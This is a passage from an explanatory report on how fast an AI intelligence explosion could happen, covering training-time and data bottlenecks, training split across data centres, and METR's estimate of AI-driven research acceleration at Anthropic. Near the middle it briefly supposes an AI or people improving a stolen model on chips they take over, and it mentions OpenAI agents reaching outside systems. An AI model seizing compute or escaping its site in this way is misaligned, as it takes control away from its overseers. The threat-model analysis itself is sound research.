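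Developers could shorten the longer rounds. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, accept that training a model from scratch takes months but think workarounds could still allow a runaway loop. For example, a developer could use efficiency gains to train faster. Finishing a 100-day run in a week on the same chips would require methods about 14 times as efficient. But the developer would first have to find those methods, and would then have the same model sooner, not a better one.

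A developer could also train smaller models, or spread a run over more chips. Colossus 2 has 30 times as many chips as the 50,000-chip run above used, and could finish that run in under four days if the work could be divided perfectly, which is unlikely. This might be the most practical way to fit several rounds into six weeks. But each new model would have to be much smaller than the largest one the data centre could train with more time, so better algorithms would have to compensate for its smaller size.

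A limit on the length of rounds doesn't make self-improvement safe. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's worth of progress every year. Six weeks would then bring more than a year's progress, which at the recent rate is roughly an eightfold gain in efficiency. A government that took six weeks to agree on a response would by then be dealing with a quite different AI.

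### Data for work that is hard to check

AI learns quickly where it can check its own answers. It can generate many mathematics problems, try to solve them and train on the solutions that pass. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. AI can't learn as quickly from decisions that take years to check, such as a company's ten-year strategy.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out the sceptical argument with the help of Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI. Reed thinks data will slow an intelligence explosion because AI first needs data to master AI research. That research includes judging which questions are worth asking, coordinating dozens of projects and running computing clusters the size of small towns. Much of the knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some doesn't exist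 yet because nobody has done the studies, so even an AI that learns more efficiently from data would lack the data it needs.

Collecting the data would be slow too. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, describing the work aloud and answering the AI's questions. He suspects this would take months, the first attempt would fail, and such delays would add several years to a takeoff. Simulations may not help much, since an AI that doesn't understand a messy workplace can't create a realistic copy of one to practise in.

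Companies already pay heavily for this kind of data. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) puts the industry that supplies it at $10 billion. A supplier might, for example, hire an expert in cross-border company buyouts to design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI agents now speed up parts of the work, such as interviewing the expert. But Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds these environments for AI developers, told Transformer that the supply of top experts is limited and that rushing the work produces "slop".

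Davidson replies, in Forethought's article on data bottlenecks, that AI would master AI research first, inside the company, where it can study its own mistakes and practise on the real work. It would then design a better way of learning. The method used to train a network on chess also works for Go, even though the chess network itself plays Go badly. Engineers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. Davidson expects a learning method developed on digital tasks to work elsewhere too, so that the AI would need no more examples of a job than a person does.

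He concedes two delays. First, developers now improve their data partly by drawing on human experts. Once AI is better than those experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. Second, AI knows today's methods from millions of articles and programs that people wrote. When it invents a successor to the transformer, it will have only its own account to learn from, and it might fall below human level at using its own invention. It could write a large body of practice material, but that would take time and chips.

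Davidson thinks such delays would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Steps that would have taken eight, four and two weeks might take 12, six and three, so progress would still accelerate. He would be surprised if the software takeoff took more than twice as long. His reply is weakest here, because the proportion might change. Transformer cites some guesses that generating data already takes about 20% of developers' compute. If each new generation of AI needs more elaborate examples, that share will grow and leave fewer chips for experiments.

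The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to be sceptical. Transformer quotes him as expecting AI to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. He now forecasts, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

One of them, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part of AI research is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't cheat. Patel (2026) answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures already exist. Developers can check how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. The first is the easiest to use, but it doesn't show when a model will be able to do a particular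 job, as Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021. The video game test is better because it measures learning itself.

Patel also disputes that better data has to come from experts in each field. With Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, he compared public pretraining datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that the data explained more of the progress than the designs did. The data had improved mainly because AI researchers got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text, and AI could learn to do both. This is useful evidence about pretraining, but it doesn't cover the reinforcement learning environments that McIntyre's company builds, where the shortage of experts is worst. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that filtering may be a gain developers can make only once.

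Another critic, who uses AI at work every day, said he saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve famous open problems in mathematics but can't edit his videos. Still, it is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, and he expects automated research to produce a similar improvement, about six years of progress, in one year. That would be extremely fast but still much slower than a takeoff in weeks.

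Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely that AI will first speed up in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and lag in everything else. Davidson's timetable also allows for a lag. He suggests that a thousand people in each job could record their work for four months, which would give AI about 300 years of experience in that job, and he guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software takeoff. So even if his reply is right, superintelligence at nearly all intellectual work would take months. But an AI that was superhuman only at AI research, programming and hacking might already give its developer a decisive lead.

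For this narrower version, training time is the greatest obstacle to a timescale of weeks. A shortage of experiments might prevent a software-only takeoff altogether, or it might matter little if σ is high enough. Data might double the time, from three weeks to six. But whatever the effect of experiments and data, a developer could not finish a pretraining run like GPT-4.5's in six weeks.

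## Whether the process has to run in one place

Pretraining is the slowest part of AI development and the part that most needs chips to be close together. If a takeoff required large pretraining runs, that would be a good technical reason to expect it to happen in one data centre. The reason mostly disappears if a takeoff can happen without such runs, or if a developer can split them between sites.

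### Why a training run needs closely linked chips

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split each copy across many. Some chips hold different layers of the network, and others share the multiplications within a layer. The chips have to exchange intermediate results to process even one piece of text, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes exchanges several times a second. Developers normally keep this traffic inside one data centre.

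The second kind of traffic runs between copies of the model. A large training run uses many copies at once, each working on its own share of the text. In each *step*, the chips running a copy calculate a small change to each of its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. The chips then average these changes across all the copies and apply the average to each one, so that every copy starts the next step identical. Because this exchange happens only once per step, it is much easier to carry out over a long distance than the first kind.

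In conventional training, every copy of the model has to finish a step before any can start the next, so one broken chip can stop the whole run. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, which means one fails about every 26 seconds. A conventional run would spend 27% of its time on useful work, or 58% if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure.

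Moving data also limits the size of a training run, even at one site. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the limit for an efficient three-month run at about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations with present technology. Existing sites are well below this limit. At 30% of its peak speed, Colossus 2 would perform less than a fifth as many operations in 90 days.

### Work that can happen anywhere

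Small experiments are easy to spread across data centres. If a large run uses 50,000 H100s for 100 days, an experiment a thousandth that size would use 500 chips for ten days. A developer could run hundreds of these experiments at a dozen sites and send only the results between sites.

Copies of a finished model can also run at different sites. Each copy needs a closely linked group of chips, but the groups need to send little data to each other. Copies working as researchers at different sites would mostly exchange text and code, and an ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry about 200 million words a second.

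In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem (*rollouts*), a program scores them, and the training chips then update the model to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes up most of the chip time. A slightly outdated copy of the model, often two to five updates behind, can generate them, so the chips running it don't have to wait for each update.

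Prime Intellect tested this on scattered machines with its model INTELLECT-2, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). More than 800 groups of chips produced rollouts, using four times as much compute as the machines that did the training. The company trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in one place, so the test doesn't show how well the method works at the scale of a leading developer.

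Each site also needs new versions of the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes and would need about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. That could be too slow for a fast reinforcement learning run, but large companies have much faster links.

### The traffic between two sites

Suppose two sites pretrain this trillion-parameter model together, each on half the text. When they synchronise, each has to send the other 16 trillion bits. A step takes five seconds, the figure that Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses for a very large 100-day run.

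To add no more than 5% to the training time, each transfer must finish within a quarter of a second, so the link must carry 64 terabits a second in each direction. If the sites synchronise only every 500 steps, they compute for about 42 minutes between transfers, and each transfer can take 125 seconds. The link then needs to carry 128 gigabits a second, 1/500 as much.

The chips can also keep working during a transfer, but they then apply the changes slightly late. The last column of the table applies if each transfer takes up the whole interval.

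| When the sites synchronise | Link speed if chips wait, adding 5% to training time | Link speed if chips keep working |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 64 terabits a second | 3.2 terabits a second |
| After every 500 steps | 128 gigabits a second | 6.4 gigabits a second |
| After every 500 steps, with changes rounded to 4 bits | 32 gigabits a second | 1.6 gigabits a second |

Dedicated fibre can already meet the highest of these requirements over a moderate distance. In 2026 the infrastructure company WhiteFiber joined two data centres into one cluster, which its supplier DriveNets called the first commercial cluster of its kind, according to Telecompaper's *DriveNets partners WhiteFiber to deploy logical AI supercluster*. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an advertisement by another supplier, gives the link's speed as 136 terabits a second over 83 kilometres.

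A business internet connection could meet the two lowest figures in the last column. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second would be too slow for either, since it would take three days to send one uncompressed update. Distance itself hardly matters, because a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about five milliseconds.

### Training that synchronises less often

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, the best-known method for synchronising less often. Each site starts with the same model, trains it separately for a number of steps, and then calculates the change in its parameters since the last synchronisation. The sites average these changes, use the result to update a shared model, and start again from that model. In the original experiments, sites trained for up to 500 steps between synchronisations with only a small loss of quality.

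The sites' models drift apart between exchanges, so combining them is harder than averaging the changes from a single step. Douillard, Rush and their co-authors found that the changes from different sites point in almost unrelated directions, so the average of eight is only about a third as long as each one. They got better results with 16 groups of chips by averaging the lengths and directions separately for most of the model.

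The practical loss from splitting training across sites is less certain. Epoch AI calculates from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the training compute. If the trend held, training across 10,000 sites would take six times as much compute for the same result. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also treats the loss of quality from combining models as the method's main weakness. But Douillard and colleagues, using eight groups of chips, matched ordinary training on models of up to nine billion parameters.

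Splitting a run across sites can be worthwhile even if it wastes a third of the computing power, since eight equal sites would still do the work of more than five. But the loss may be different at larger scale, because the models in that comparison were tiny compared with the trillion-parameter model in the example above.

The 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also stops the groups from waiting for each other. If one breaks down, the others carry on and it catches up later. In the simulation with 1.2 million chips, using eight groups kept the share of useful work at 88%. Developers therefore have a reason to adopt such methods even if they keep all their chips in one building.

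*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a test in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links carried two to five gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can often provide. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with ordinary synchronisation over the same links. That comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because a company planning an ordinary run across sites would first install faster links. The test is better evidence that a developer could start training a model across several regions without laying new cable.

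The method can also use spare chips during a run. In one experiment with a two-billion-parameter model, using four times as many chips for half of the computation cut the training time by 38%, out of a possible 50%.

### One company's sites and the open internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of training across sites. A large company can link its own data centres, or many separate participants can pool their chips over the internet. Linking a company's own data centres is much further along.

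Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft has described a network meant to support large training runs across distant regions. Google has several campuses around Omaha and several more around Columbus. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* calls training across buildings and campuses a growing industry focus.

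Electricity is the main reason large AI clusters are spreading beyond single data centres. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that power and cooling are driving this shift for clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks between regions.

Epoch AI has worked out how a company could train a model with 72 trillion parameters across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would use 10 gigawatts in total and sit next to gas power plants with spare capacity. Synchronising them after every step over a 4,800-kilometre fibre network would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

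The plan assumes each site can coordinate its own chips. That may be the harder problem, because the run would use 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, more than twice the efficient limit in Epoch AI's other study. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can power them. Links between sites add points of failure, fibre across several states needs permits, and a future training method might need more communication than today's.

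In a takeoff lasting weeks, nobody would have time to lay new fibre between data centres. A developer could synchronise them after every training step only where fast links already existed. Elsewhere it would have to use a method like DiLoCo, which synchronises less often and could begin at once because it requires only a change of software.

Training runs over the internet are much smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest as of March 2026, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion *tokens* (pieces of text). Participants could join and leave freely, and most needed only one group of eight Nvidia B200 chips.

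After every 30 steps, each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each, and saved the rest to add to later updates. An update, including the positions of the changes, was about two gigabytes instead of 288.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text in a conventional cluster, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests. The comparison is rough, because the training data differed and LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, but it shows that training over the internet can produce a competent model of this size.

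The run used about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a leading model from 2025. Internet training projects have been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that decentralised training runs will catch up with the largest data-centre runs this decade, mainly because the participants can't gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have completed a run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days. That is about as much computation as GPT-4's training used, but only about a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could do far more, but a company that can raise that much can build an efficient data centre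 instead.

### How much of a developer's compute is at one site

The largest AI data centre by power in November 2026 is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing equipment can draw 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 at Colossus 2 and 824 at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, so its chips must do more computation per watt. Most of these sites are campuses with several buildings, so a takeoff confined to one building would usually have to run on less than a site's full capacity.

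Developers spread their compute over many sites, some much more than others. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of each developer's total compute in December 2025 with its figures for individual sites at about that time.

| Developer | Total compute, in H100-equivalents | A large site it used | Capacity of that site | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,740,000 | Abilene | 250,000 | 14% |
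| Google DeepMind | 1,580,000 | New Albany, Ohio | 210,000 | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 39% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Colossus 2 | 280,000 | 46% |

These shares are rough. Anthropic's total could be from 840,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which would put New Carlisle's share between 27% and 56%. OpenAI also used a larger site in Atlanta, with about 370,000 H100-equivalents, but shared it with Microsoft. Google may use part of New Albany for other work. SpaceXAI's compute was the most concentrated, with about nine-tenths of it at the company's two Colossus sites in Memphis.

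Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so the hardware they use belongs to several cloud companies. Rivals can also share a data centre, as SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor do at Colossus 2.

The capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 now has well over half the capacity that OpenAI's entire fleet had at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about half of that fleet for research and development and the rest to serve customers, so one site can now support a larger research programme than OpenAI had a year ago.

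AI companies' total computing capacity has grown too. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026. If its capacity grew in proportion, the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projected for the Abilene data centre by November would be about a fifth of OpenAI's total.

### Which kinds of takeoff fit where

Nothing in the software loop requires more than one large site. A site like Colossus 2 could run the AI researchers, their experiments, reinforcement learning and, given enough time, even pretraining. The main drawback of staying at one site is that it would slow the process down.

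Tom Davidson guesses that tripling compute might make the later part of a software takeoff two to three times faster. If the same relationship holds for other amounts of compute, a takeoff that would last three weeks on Anthropic's whole fleet would last five to eight weeks at New Carlisle alone, using the 2025 shares. One that would last three weeks on OpenAI's whole fleet would last about ten to 21 weeks at Abilene alone. A developer might accept the delay to keep its work secret, but one worried about its rivals probably would not.

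A takeoff at a large developer would more likely use all of its data centres than just one. The largest site could handle the training that needs fast links between chips, while the others ran experiments, rollouts and copies of the AI. If someone shut down one site, or a rule limited the size of each cluster (see "Governing a takeoff of weeks at one site"), the company could move much of the work elsewhere. Losing the site with the fastest links would set the company back most if it still depended on large pretraining runs.

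OpenAI's own agents reached outside systems in July 2026, so a process that starts at one site may not stay there.

A takeoff on scattered chips would probably have to start from a powerful model that someone else had already trained, either released by its developer or stolen. People, or the AI itself, could then improve it through small experiments and reinforcement learning on whatever chips they could rent or take over. The five leading developers used only about 39% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so there would be plenty of other chips to look for. But owners would notice if someone took over a large share of them, and US rules restrict some remote use of chips (see "Governing a slower takeoff across many sites").

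Pretraining a leading model from scratch on such chips is much less plausible for now. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, it would take almost four years before a run the size of Covenant-72B's could match Grok 4, which was trained with a thousand times the compute. Byrnes's brain-like AI would be an exception if it needs as little compute as he thinks it may, because then a small cluster almost anywhere could be enough.

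## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

A rapid takeoff, whether at one site or several, requires AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Until recently, outsiders knew little about how much AI was speeding up research beyond what developers chose to publish. The most detailed outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

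### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

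Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is a series of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. It includes models Anthropic never released, dated by when most employees could use them. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. If effective compute used to grow roughly tenfold a year, it grew about 80-fold in the past year.

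METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

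The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because benchmarks need answers that someone can grade, and much of AI research doesn't produce them. An experiment can have a clear result and still leave a researcher unsure what to try next. Benchmarks also stop being informative once models solve nearly everything in them, and METR notes that Anthropic's are getting close to that point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty with public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

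### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

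METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together, so the redactions are unlikely to hide decisive proof. But readers still have to take METR's word for more than they should. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and making its models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

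A public document can leave out much of what the private version contains. In August, for example, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own warning threshold for acceleration (see "Governing a slower takeoff across many sites").

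### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues use the 1.7 figure and say it is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

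It surprised most forecasters. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

A pseudonymous AI blogger offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced *reasoning models*, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have contributed much to the speedup. Anthropic's models didn't begin to improve about twice as fast until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit from reasoning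 training a year later.

This fits the timing well and would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes everyone's models. METR in effect answers that something other than the original cause now sustains the acceleration, but Anthropic has redacted the reasons. Outsiders could look instead at *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. A speed-up that came only from reasoning training would leave the trend in loss unchanged. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December, after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his company's.

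Others suspected that one unusually good model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had distorted the trend. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped with its arrival in April 2026 and then continued at the old pace. The unreleased models make this hard to defend, because they continue the steeper climb. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted both a jump and a change of slope to METR's data and got a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. He suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached double.

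Hiring may also have contributed. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention it, and one of them says it was probably the biggest factor. Another prefers an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

This evidence seems to best support an AI-driven speed-up of between 1.3 and 1.8 times. The speed-up is probably real, since METR saw far more evidence than its critics and had reason to be careful. But the 80% figure is a guess by people who disagreed with one another, and every conclusion drawn from it is sensitive to its size.

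### From double the progress to ten times the research

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on the assessment or see its redacted parts, argues that the result is much more significant than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she starts from a doubling of overall progress and works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working.

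She starts from effective compute, which combines compute and algorithmic efficiency. AI has sped up only algorithmic efficiency. If half of past progress came from efficiency and half from compute, efficiency has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double its pace. If two-thirds came from efficiency, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain, she widens the range to between two and three times.

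Researchers also need experiments. Cotra assumes that their labour and experiment compute matter equally and that each can partly replace the other (an elasticity of substitution of one; see "Whether experiments, training time and data hold the process back"). With the same chips, the rate of progress in efficiency then grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done to make progress two to three times as fast.

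Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, hiring and more compute made up for the growing difficulty of finding new ones. To keep up the new pace, AI has to help more over time, so the figure needs to be higher after several months than at the start. Cotra settles on about ten, and says a much higher or lower figure is plausible.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. That is a larger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people.

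The table repeats the first two steps of her calculation for different starting points, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The lower figure in each range applies if two-thirds of past progress came from efficiency, and the higher one applies if half did.

| Speed-up of overall progress due to AI | Speed-up of progress in efficiency | Speed-up of researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2 to 3 times |
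| 1.7 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4 to 6 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

The top row is roughly what METR's figure for all developers would imply if AI caused 80% of the increase. A twofold or threefold speedup in researchers' work is much more plausible than a tenfold one, and much less alarming.

The assumption about experiments matters as much as the starting point. If labour counted for only a third of the combined input, efficiency would grow with the cube root of labour, and researchers would have to work about 16 to 27 times faster to double overall progress. Nobody has reported a speedup that large, so either labour counts for more or AI has contributed less than METR thinks. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of progress in efficiency. If AI has really made that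 pace 2.5 times as fast, experiments must limit progress less than those values imply.

Cotra points out that her tenfold figure is close to what Anthropic's staff say. In informal Slack polls in October, employees voted with emoji on how much faster the company's best internal model made them, and the average was about 12 times. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. People were judging their own work, and an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait days for chips.

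### Superintelligence within a year?

If better AI speeds up the researchers who improve it, the speed-up should grow. Cotra says that naively extrapolating this growth leads to superintelligence within a year.

A simplified calculation shows where such a short time can come from. It assumes that the pace doubles each time AI research makes as much progress as it used to make in two years. The last step of that size took 12 months. The next would take six months, and each later step would take half as long as the one before, so all the future steps would fit into one year, as in Yudkowsky's example of researchers who run on the computers they are improving. A takeoff of weeks would come at the end of that year, after many months in which the acceleration was obvious to anyone inside the company.

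The extrapolation fails if the pace doesn't keep doubling. METR's main estimate is a straight line that became steeper in October 2025, which means that progress is fast but no longer accelerating. If the blogger who credits reasoning training is right, the line may stay straight. dprkay's reading, with 1.5 times for much of the year and two times now, would mean that progress is still accelerating. The data are too noisy to show which reading is right.

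On Cotra's own assumptions, each doubling of the pace of efficiency gains requires researchers to work at least four times as fast as before. After a tenfold speed-up, the next three doublings would require total speed-ups of at least 40, 160 and 640 times. AI could provide the first tenfold speed-up by taking over programming, which people already knew how to specify and check. Later gains have to come from the remaining work, such as deciding which experiments to run. If people still do a tenth of the original work at their old speed, research can never go more than ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest.

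*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding is useful because METR saw the internal data. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, and a bottleneck may not be visible until research is fast enough to reach it.

Lifland and colleagues' extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The February date comes from runs of their model that match a current speed-up of 1.7-fold. The mid-2028 date assumes that the speed-ups staff report will keep growing exponentially. An extrapolation that continues the recent trend, with no further acceleration, gives a date by the end of 2027. These dates are for an AI that can replace human researchers, which in most accounts is the beginning of a software-only takeoff.

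In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027, puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 at more than 50%.

### What developers report about themselves

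Anthropic has published more figures on this than its rivals. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic admits that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues in a METR research note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, that under standard economic assumptions an eightfold rise in code still implies that individual researchers work more than twice as fast.

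In a March survey of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold. On Cotra's assumptions, that would already have made overall progress at least 1.5 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the wording of the question and how long respondents had spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and objected to its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

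Tests with a fixed goal are more informative. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These gains depend heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so the comparison between models is more meaningful than the 52-fold figure alone.

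In another experiment, Claude agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't carry over well to full-sized models, which is the problem with small experiments discussed earlier.

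Anthropic also tried to measure Claude's judgement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better 64% of the time, according to another Claude model that could see how the session turned out. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, Claude models suggested something better only about 20% of the time.

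People still have a lot to do. Anthropic's employees can't review code as fast as Claude produces it, and they have more promising ideas than they can pursue. Bot Mutiny reports that AI still can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR they saw "signs of life". AI-driven research used only about 12% of research compute in the July week mentioned earlier. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, expects this to change quickly. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

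OpenAI's researchers are also using agents much more. dprkay reads one of the company's graphs as showing that a researcher at the 90th percentile of use was using $7,500 worth of AI a day by 15 August, about twice as much as on 10 July. If that doubled every five weeks for another six months, it would reach roughly $240,000 a day. OpenAI's real cost may be a tenth of the listed price, but dprkay thinks this leaves room for only a few more doublings.

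Public records of discoveries could provide a check independent of developers' surveys. In August 2026, Cunningham and Rush's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* used such records to study whether language models had raised the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Even a clear rise in these fields would be only indirect evidence about a takeoff, because the methods that make a new model cheaper to train, unlike software flaws and theorems, usually stay inside the company that found them.

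### Smaller training runs than outsiders thought

In December, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has contributed more than compute to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Outside estimates had usually been too high.

This slightly weakens Cotra's inference. If four-fifths of past progress came from efficiency, doubling the overall pace of progress requires efficiency to improve only 2.25 times as fast, and researchers to work about five times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

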